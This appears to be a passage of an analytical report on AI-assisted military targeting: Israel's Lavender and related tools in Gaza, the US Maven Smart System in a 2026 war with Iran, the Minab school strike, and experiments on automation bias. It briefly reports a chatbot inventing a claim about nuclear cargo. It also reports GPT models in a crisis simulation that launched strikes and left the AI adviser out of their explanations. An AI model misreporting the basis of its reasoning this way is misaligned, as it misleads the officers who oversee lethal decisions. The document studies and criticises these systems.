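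Even so, the limit on civilian deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's errors. If the army carried out 100 strikes, 90 on militants and ten on wrongly marked men, and each killed the full 15 civilians allowed, 1,510 civilians would die, including the ten men. A perfect list would prevent 160 of those deaths. Keeping the faulty list but lowering the limit to five would prevent 1,000. Actual strikes often killed fewer people than the limit allowed, and some killed more, so these figures are not estimates of the toll. They do suggest that arguments about Lavender's accuracy can distract from the limit itself, which people set.

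### From a name to a house

Lavender's list did not show where anyone was. Other programs did that, and each had its own errors.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, covers buildings and other objects. The IDF says it suggests those with a possible military use, which an analyst must then examine. The former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, and the system produced 100 a day. The Washington Post describes the Gospel more broadly, as an umbrella system that also drew on estimates from other programs.

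Where's Daddy? tracked people whom the army had already marked and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered the family home. It appears to have used mobile phone locations, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. They see its link to the target lists as part of a trend towards machines that pass their outputs to other machines. One officer told Abraham that, on their own initiative, they had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because attacks had slowed.

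Software then estimated how many civilians were in the house. Officers told Abraham that the program took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half had left, a house with ten pre-war residents was counted as having five, even if three displaced families had just moved in. A soldier described a related method to The Washington Post, in which analysts compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast with the district's normal population. A building turned green on the screen if its estimated occupancy was 25% or less. This method missed children without phones and adults whose batteries had died.

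The errors compound along this chain. If 90% of the names are right and, to use an invented figure, the person is still in the house when the bomb falls in 80% of cases, a militant is present in only 72% of strikes. Officers did encounter this problem. One recalled a target who came home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had left with his family, and two other families with children were inside. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else.

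By the end of this process, an approving officer could have a name with a score above the threshold, an alert that the person was home and a civilian count below the limit. All three were estimates, but the officer received them as facts. The Washington Post reported that individual analysts could see the information behind a prediction, but that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. To question the result, an officer would have had to recheck work that colleagues and programs had already finished, and according to B., there were dozens more targets to approve that day.

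In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. Officers said the army dropped this check for junior suspects to save time, and often did not know whether the target was dead. The army therefore did not use the results of strikes to correct the estimates or test the 90% figure.

### SKYNET

The United States had built a program with a similar purpose years earlier. SKYNET, known from leaked American intelligence slides, scored mobile phone users in Pakistan. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that it was meant to find people who carried messages for terrorist organisations.

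Couriers are so rare among phone users that even a low false-alarm rate would fill such a program's list with innocent people. If, hypothetically, it screened 50 million users and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the list would hold 50,000 innocent people. This rate is not comparable with Lavender's 10%, because it is a share of the innocent people screened, while Lavender's is a share of the people flagged.

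Whether that does any harm depends on how the agency uses SKYNET's scores. It may prefer to follow a courier, who can lead it to a commander, and a long list of weak leads is tolerable if analysts only use it to decide whose calls to study. It is not publicly known whether a SKYNET score ever put someone on a strike list, or how much other evidence officials would have wanted first. SKYNET can therefore be compared with Lavender only in its method, although officers have described how names marked by Lavender led to strikes.

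### Did officers decide, or only sign?

If the military's account is right, Lavender is ordinary decision support. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenge the assumption that such tools merely assist. Drawing on reports on Gaza, they argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. The interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) goes further, presenting an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law.

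Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that Lavender's makers intended it as a store of intelligence for looking up people of interest, but that the army may have used it to validate targets. That seems the most likely explanation, because the same database can serve both purposes. An analyst who spends five hours on a name and is free to reject it has chosen the target, but if the analyst only listens for a man's voice, the choice was made when the score passed the threshold. The analyst can still refuse the target, but the only remaining check cannot show whether a man is a civilian.

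A different argument is about who was responsible. Kahn and colleagues write that the use of Lavender reflected "the confidence levels accepted by human commanders", which they equate with Israel's established rules of engagement. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point in The National (2024). Omand said that if things were going wrong, the cause was people setting the wrong rules, not machines malfunctioning.

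They are right that Lavender did not set its own threshold, but this hardly rebuts the officers, who said the same thing. B. said people lowered the threshold because others demanded targets. The army accepted the 10% error rate after its own staff measured it. Calling the rules "established" is also odd, since the military reportedly loosened them at the start of the war.

A commander who accepts a 90% confidence level for a list of 37,000 people knows that about 3,700 of the names are wrong but not which ones. This is a human decision about the list, and the commander should answer for it, but it is not the separate judgment about each person that the IDF says it makes. It is also unclear which commander made this decision, because Abraham's article gives neither the threshold nor the rank of whoever changed it. The officer who added 1,200 people to the tracking system said that "such decisions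 were not made at high levels".

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, places the decision higher still. The essay, also in +972, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets", and demanded that it bring down buildings. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that AI made killing on this scale possible and made it look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions.

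The first half of that argument is hard to prove. The 15,000 targets include many that had nothing to do with Lavender, and one officer said the army also toppled evacuated high-rises for "deterrence". If E. is right that the army stopped bombing junior militants to save munitions, then munitions limited the bombing more than the supply of names did. Leaders who did not care about targets might have ordered much of the same destruction without any scores. The second half needs less proof, because it depends only on how the approvals worked. An officer who had 20 seconds to listen to a voice could still record that a person had approved the strike.

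## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

Israeli officers in Gaza used separate programs to mark people, track them home and count the civilians inside. The American military uses one program, the Maven Smart System made by Palantir, for most of the steps between spotting a target and striking it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a primary school was among the buildings hit that morning. In the first 24 hours they struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, as O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

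### From drone video to a targeting system

When Project Maven began in 2017, its first models only searched drone video and alerted an intelligence analyst when an object of interest appeared. Analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching that video for small signs of a threat, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave to a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026.

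According to Stanley, better recognition was not enough, because analysts still had to move their findings through PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. Maven's engineers therefore sat with military staff, studied how they worked and built tools for the whole process. Connecting the steps also made false alerts more dangerous, because a detection can now lead to a weapon assignment and a plan of attack.

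Little is publicly known about how often Maven's detections are correct. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved considerably since then. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI is often more accurate than any analyst alone, but his statement gives no accuracy figure.

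### From a detection to a strike

Most of what outsiders know about Maven's screens comes from Stanley's public demonstrations and from Palantir. Both Stanley and Palantir have an interest in making the system look good.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk Stanley gave about Maven at a Palantir conference on 12 March. The software first combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a map of the battlefield, called a "common operating picture". A truck like the one beside the barn would appear on this map as a detection. People choose which data go in, but a model can mark the truck without anyone first selecting that barn.

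In target nomination, the next step, the detection enters what Stanley calls a "workflow", where military leaders consider it as a possible target. Stanley said in a video described by the American television station KTVZ that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. It is unclear whether a person must start the nomination. KTVZ describes software that can move possible targets into the workflow, while the website Techyes describes users clicking through the steps. Neither mentions a threshold that a detection must reach.

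Next, Maven pairs the target with a weapon. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. A user can click to advance the proposal.

The next step is approval. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes three human actions around this point: analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the strike and a commander makes the final decision. These actions matter more than any of the clicks, but a product demonstration is a poor way to learn how long they take or how often anyone rejects a strike.

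The last step is sending the approved strike to whoever will carry it out. Tamara Rozouvan of the defence publisher Janes, who spoke to Palantir representatives in May 2026, reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system itself connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. These trials do not establish that American forces fired this way in Iran. This arrangement still has a human in the loop, but the approval may be the last human action before impact.

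### What the Pentagon's figures measure

Stanley gave the subcommittee several impressive figures, none of which measures whether the targets were the right ones.

He said that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. This is a count of targets struck, and the number of attacks may differ. Israel, for example, had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March, or almost two strikes per target, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The figure of 13,000 also does not show how many targets Maven proposed and how many were on lists that people had drawn up before the war.

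The "over 50 thousand users" are all the people with access to the platform, from deployed troops to the President, so the figure is not a count of people checking targets in Iran. In the statement, Stanley mentions hundreds of users working at the same time.

The claim that Maven compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" is the hardest to interpret because it gives no start or end point for the timing. At an earlier demonstration, Stanley said the process from detection to engagement had taken hours, not days, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools turned processes of hours "and sometimes even days" into seconds, but he was talking about sifting data. The seconds are therefore probably the time the software needs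 to search, match and draft. They would leave almost no time for a legal review and the commander's decision.

Stanley also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Synchronising here seems to mean coordinating many units and targets, which is a larger job than processing one detection and would explain why it still takes hours.

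According to O'Connor, American forces struck their 13,000th target one month into the war. Over the 29 days from 28 February to 28 March, that averages about 450 targets a day, or one every 3.2 minutes. On the first day the interval was under 90 seconds. The pace then held fairly steady, since Central Command had reached 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, an average of about 460 a day.

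At 450 targets a day, or about one every three minutes, each target can still get more than three minutes of review, because many people work at once and staff can check some targets long before a war. If 50 reviewers were on duty at every hour of the day, they would have 1,200 working hours between them, or 2 hours and 40 minutes per target. Ten reviewers would have 32 minutes per target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to look separately, each would have about 11 minutes.

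The time available for each target depends on staffing as much as on software, and the Pentagon had been cutting some of the relevant staff. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. In a twelve-hour day, one person could have spent 96 seconds on each of 450 targets, while ten people dividing the targets between them could have spent 16 minutes on each.

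If Maven assembles in seconds what used to take an afternoon, analysts could spend the time saved checking what is in the target building. Officials have mostly described using that time to generate more targets. According to Techyes, one official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, that the technology had taken the United States from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models raised this to as many as 5,000. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* cites a Central Command claim of generating 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, the software would produce as many targets in 27 minutes as American forces struck on an average day. Staff could be very selective with so many extra targets, but there is no public figure for how many proposals they rejected.

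### Claude's reported role

Officials have confirmed on the record that American forces used Maven in Iran. The evidence that language models were used is weaker. Stanley's written statement does not mention Claude, the model made by Anthropic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven, and several news organisations report the same. These sources disagree about what Claude did there.

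The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. If Claude had proposed 1,000 targets, and the attackers struck just over 1,000 that day, people would have rejected almost none of its proposals. It seems more likely that Claude helped to sort or summarise sites already in military databases, and that "suggested" is a loose word for this. This is a guess, and checking it would require records the Pentagon has not released.

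Claude's use in military operations was already contentious. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* notes that the Wall Street Journal reported in February that Claude was used in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms the same month.

Torpey describes the one reported case of a language model producing a dangerous falsehood. A special operations analyst's chatbot produced a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. The case shows that a false estimate can enter an operation as fluent text with no score attached, but it does not show that this happened in the choice of bombing targets.

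### The school in Minab

Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, in the southern town of Minab. The strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. on 28 February. A resident told researchers that staff started asking parents at around 10 to collect their children (Amnesty International, *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45.

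Torpey writes that two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name and traced family groups, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, reports 168 dead. Airwars' count is a minimum, so the higher figure does not contradict it.

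In March President Trump said that Iran had hit the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. According to the officials Bloomberg cited, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. As of June, the American government had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

The official inquiry into the Minab school strike has been slow. The New York Times reported that by 11 March investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame. In July lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Three days later CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that military leaders had not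 ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited another Bloomberg story, which said the Pentagon would withhold the nearly finished report until after 3 November at the earliest. The only public account of the report's contents comes from unnamed officials who described it to Bloomberg.

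In September, United Nations investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They said it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". This finding concerns the duty to take precautions, which applies whether or not a program had recommended the school.

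### Old data, missed warnings and trust in the software

The missiles apparently hit the building they were aimed at, but the military was wrong about what the building was. In Wolf's terms, this is an error of classification, unlike the bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade.

The error began with an old record in American databases, which had listed the compound as a military site for years. Torpey reports that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017, and that a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder reports that staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the record,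 and that the images used for the strike were seven years old.

A record like this is an estimate that becomes less reliable with age, although it looks the same on the screen. If 1% of the sites on a target list stopped being military each year and nobody updated the list, about 7% of the entries, or 70 in every 1,000, would be wrong after seven years. The 1% is hypothetical, and most entries on a real list would be more recent. But even a much lower rate would put some civilian buildings among 1,000 targets, and a program that ranks entries by military importance can't find them unless it also checks the age of each entry or compares it with newer evidence.

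Maven does not seem to have made that check. The officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time to confirm the targets. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site.

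Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies. Palantir may be right that Maven worked as designed, but the design could still have lacked a check that users thought they had.

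Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames the analysts who build target lists. Its sources, former officials and people familiar with the campaign, say that people missed subtle changes in the satellite images and that AI would be unlikely to make this error. The first claim fits the other reports, but the second is harder to accept because software cannot detect a change if it never receives a newer image.

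Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), relaying CNN, says that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. Other staff reportedly expected Maven to give such warnings, which it did not do. Both accounts can be true, because the officers and the staff may have been different people.

The best-supported cause is the out-of-date record, followed closely by failed human review. Excessive trust in Maven probably contributed, but the evidence for it is a second-hand account of an unpublished report. No public evidence shows that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a barracks, or that Claude invented a military use for it. It is unknown whether Claude processed this record. Staff working from paper lists could have targeted the same building, but they would have needed longer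 to prepare 1,000 targets, and someone might have noticed the playground in that time.

The Pentagon has also lost people who could learn from the strike. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and officials said the remaining staff may not investigate the attack on Minab.

### Is human approval enough?

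*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. This appears to be the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which names five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts. The list includes no serving official or company representative, so the hearing is better evidence of critics' worries than of what happens at Central Command.

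Congress seems to know little about how the military is using AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found this lack of knowledge among the members who oversee the military. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was nevertheless confident that strikes had a human in the loop.

That confidence is central to the military's case. Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general, favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. In the same article, David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, places the boundary between AI that supports the sequence leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Supporters also expect better information to make strikes more precise.

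They have a good point about data. The information that would have saved the school was already on the internet and in an analyst's note, and a program that linked it to the target record would have helped more than requiring another person to sign off. Palantir's new features are meant to make such links.

The critics doubt that a right to refuse means much at this speed. Nobody has suggested that a machine launched the missiles by itself, but human approval did not protect the school. Steven Feldstein, one of the witnesses, told O'Connor that the systems serve mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, the war was still unresolved. The worry extends beyond Iran, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes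 armed forces around the world rapidly adopting AI to help choose targets and weapons and to judge how much civilian harm an attack may cause.

The Lieber Institute article contrasts the promise of precision with about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran. Two countries struck well over 16,000 targets in the war, so there was roughly one civilian death for every ten targets. This ratio alone doesn't show whether Maven made strikes more precise, because nobody knows what it would have been without Maven. Precision per strike is also the wrong measure if the software increases the number of strikes. A force that hits 100 targets a day and is wrong about 2% of them makes two mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate and raises the pace to 1,000 targets a day, the force makes ten mistakes a day.

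It is also difficult to determine AI's role after a strike. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without a record of which program proposed a target and what the approving officer saw, neither side can show that the human check works.

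A bipartisan bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require human oversight of lethal AI-enabled weapons and, for five years, make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Such verification might catch a model's misreading of an image, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. That site came from a database that people had compiled, so an officer could have used the same out-of-date record as the source without AI.

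## Experiments on whether people check what the machine tells them

A rule that a person must approve every strike prevents mistakes only if that person disagrees with the software when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how often people do this, mostly with volunteers at a computer and in a few cases with military personnel.

Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect, leading people to reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

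### The joint error rate

The damage from each tendency depends on how accurate the machine and the person are. Suppose both must say whether a truck carries a launcher. Let m be the machine's accuracy and h the accuracy of the person working alone. Let a be the share of right answers that the person abandons when the machine wrongly disagrees, and r the share of the machine's right corrections that the person rejects. If the two make their mistakes independently, the final answer is wrong with probability

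(1 − h)(1 − m) + h(1 − m)a + (1 − h)mr

The term without a or r covers the trucks that both get wrong. They agree about those, so nothing prompts a second look. The term with a is the cost of automation bias, and the term with r is the cost of algorithm aversion. With invented figures, a person who is right 80% of the time alone would make this many errors per 1,000 trucks:

| The person's habit | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 70% of the time |
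|---|---|---|
| Ignores the machine (a = 0, r = 1) | 200 | 200 |
| Always follows it (a = 1, r = 0) | 100 | 300 |
| Trusts it too much (a = 0.6, r = 0.1) | 86 | 218 |
| Trusts it too little (a = 0.1, r = 0.6) | 136 | 168 |
| Usually knows when to switch (a = 0.1, r = 0.1) | 46 | 98 |

The sceptic makes more errors with the better machine than that machine would make alone, and the trusting person makes more errors with the worse machine than without it. An officer who doesn't know how accurate the software is on today's targets can't tell whether trust or scepticism is the dangerous habit. The table also gives a wrong attack and a missed launcher the same weight, though a commander may not.

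### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether its source was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" or to be "still undergoing testing".

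Knowing a little about AI made people more likely to follow its advice. The probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% as knowledge and experience increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Few participants were near the top of the scale, so the 16% is the least certain of these figures. The figures also include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on AI, not necessarily over-reliance.

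In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured automation bias on the easier pictures, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The survey group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%), and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

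These percentages understate how often people followed bad advice, because the totals appear to include the trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, they estimated that the public followed the advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

The two groups hardly differed in algorithm aversion, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. This measure is harder to interpret because it counts everyone who kept their answer after correct advice and, judging from the totals, seems to include people whose answer was already right. The AI's advice would have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, and cadets switched in about 29 of them. If they were as accurate as in practice (77%), only about 59 of their initial answers in those trials were wrong, so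 they accepted roughly half of the corrections they needed. By the same rough method, they gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. These rates are close to those of the person in the table who trusts the machine too little.

It is unclear why the cadets were more resistant to bad advice. They knew more about AI than the public sample and were less inclined to think it more accurate than humans. But neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow bad advice in a model that controlled for West Point membership. The academy's teaching on AI may have helped, as may its military training or the way it selects students. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when chatbots had become common. And the public sample was right only 52% of the time during practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing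 have good reason to take advice.

The description of the source affected the cadets more than the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" source was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets responded sensibly to the label, so an undeserved label could mislead them. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records may have made a similar mistake.

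### A warning that contradicts the evidence

An undergraduate thesis recreated the dilemma of the 1983 Soviet false alarm, in which a warning system reported an attack that other evidence made doubtful. Its 113 participants faced five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. They had one minute and 45 seconds in each to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some saw only the indicators, while the others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI model but that the experimenter had manipulated.

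After each of the first four crises, participants learned what North Korea had done. One group's AI had been reliable throughout, while another group's had failed badly once. In the last crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants without AI, 8.8% launched a strike, compared with 31.4% of those whose AI had never failed and 9.1% of those who had seen it fail.

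The percentages are consistent with 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the main result depends on the choices of about eight participants. About two-thirds of the sample had no relevant expertise, and the result comes from a single test crisis. No group received the same assessment from a human expert, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to an adviser who has been right before.

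Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, made that comparison in a simpler task. Their 295 online participants judged whether faces were real or computer-generated. Participants agreed with AI guidance on an average of 30.5 of 40 faces when it was right and 17.9 of 40 when it was wrong. With human guidance, the averages were nearly the same, at 30.2 and 16.7 respectively. Apparent over-reliance on machines may often be a tendency to follow advice in general.

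People defer far more when they have no way to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants a rapid series of aerial images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When the robot disagreed, participants in an experiment with 135 people reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In an experiment with 423 people, they reversed it 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

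Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedure. But their participants were in a similar position to an analyst who must judge a score without seeing the intelligence behind it. They had only a faint memory to compare with the robot's opinion, whereas a cadet in the aircraft test could look at the wing again.

### Trained operators, time pressure and explanations

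*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a real military job. The participants were 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in finding threats on the seabed. They searched realistic sonar images in four sessions while staying awake for about 24 hours. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, but it missed some targets and circled some places where there were none.

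While rested, these operators accepted 27% of the wrong cues and rejected 22% of the right ones. They found 79% of the targets both with and without the software. Fatigue did not make them accept more wrong cues, but it reduced their trust in the software and made their confidence ratings a poorer guide to whether they were right. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate. The software's accuracy is secret, so outsiders can't work out whether the operators would have done better by following it more or less often.

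Medical studies give better evidence on time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and again two weeks later with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert replaced a good estimate with a bad one. A time limit made the errors in these cases larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's number, but it did not make such cases more common. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

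Showing people the reasons behind an estimate does not reliably stop them from relying on it too much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and otherwise can increase it. For example, people can easily check a box drawn around a rocket tube in a photograph, but a list of ways in which a man's phone use resembles a militant's is hard to check and may make a weak estimate more persuasive.

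Language models also raise the opposite worry, that people will ignore good advice. In one trial that *AI Consilium* reviews, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctor and AI together were not reliably better than AI alone. Some doctors were presumably rejecting good advice. Researchers can test a diagnostic model on cases with known answers, which armies often lack.

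The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, the design of the screen will favour approval before anyone has looked at the evidence.

### Two checks that fail together

It is tempting to multiply error rates. If the machine is wrong about 10% of its nominations and a reviewer misses 20% of errors, only 2% of nominations seem likely to get through as mistakes. The correct calculation is

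P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(person wrong, given that the machine is wrong)

The last factor is 20% only if the source of the machine's error does not also mislead the reviewer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and 90 of those errors come from an out-of-date record that also supplies the reviewer's screen. The reviewer can't catch those 90 but catches eight of the other ten, so 92 wrong nominations survive instead of 20. A second reviewer with the same screen would reduce the 92 only to about 90. If both reviewers had used separate evidence, only four would have survived. The old record of the school in Minab could have passed any number of reviews that relied on that same record.

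A second AI model may not be an independent check either. The crisis simulation study also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of the human participants, with ten runs in each condition. Neither model launched when it was given only the indicators. With a previously reliable AI adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. GPT-3.5's explanations for five of its nine launches left out the adviser and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. An officer who read such an explanation would think that two systems had reached the same conclusion independently.

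Those models are now very old, but the question remains open with newer ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

Reviewers who see only nominations also cannot catch what the software missed. The West Point test could not measure this kind of error because everyone answered before any advice arrived. Answering first probably made the cadets perform better than they would in an operations room. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance. Officers who used Lavender, by contrast, started from a name the program had already marked.

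Nadibaidze argues in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that the people involved need time and space to deliberate. They also need some evidence that the software did not choose for them.

### From volunteers to crews

Critics of this research reasonably doubt that volunteers, who lose nothing by misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft, resemble a trained crew. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports them. Among the studies it reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own field.

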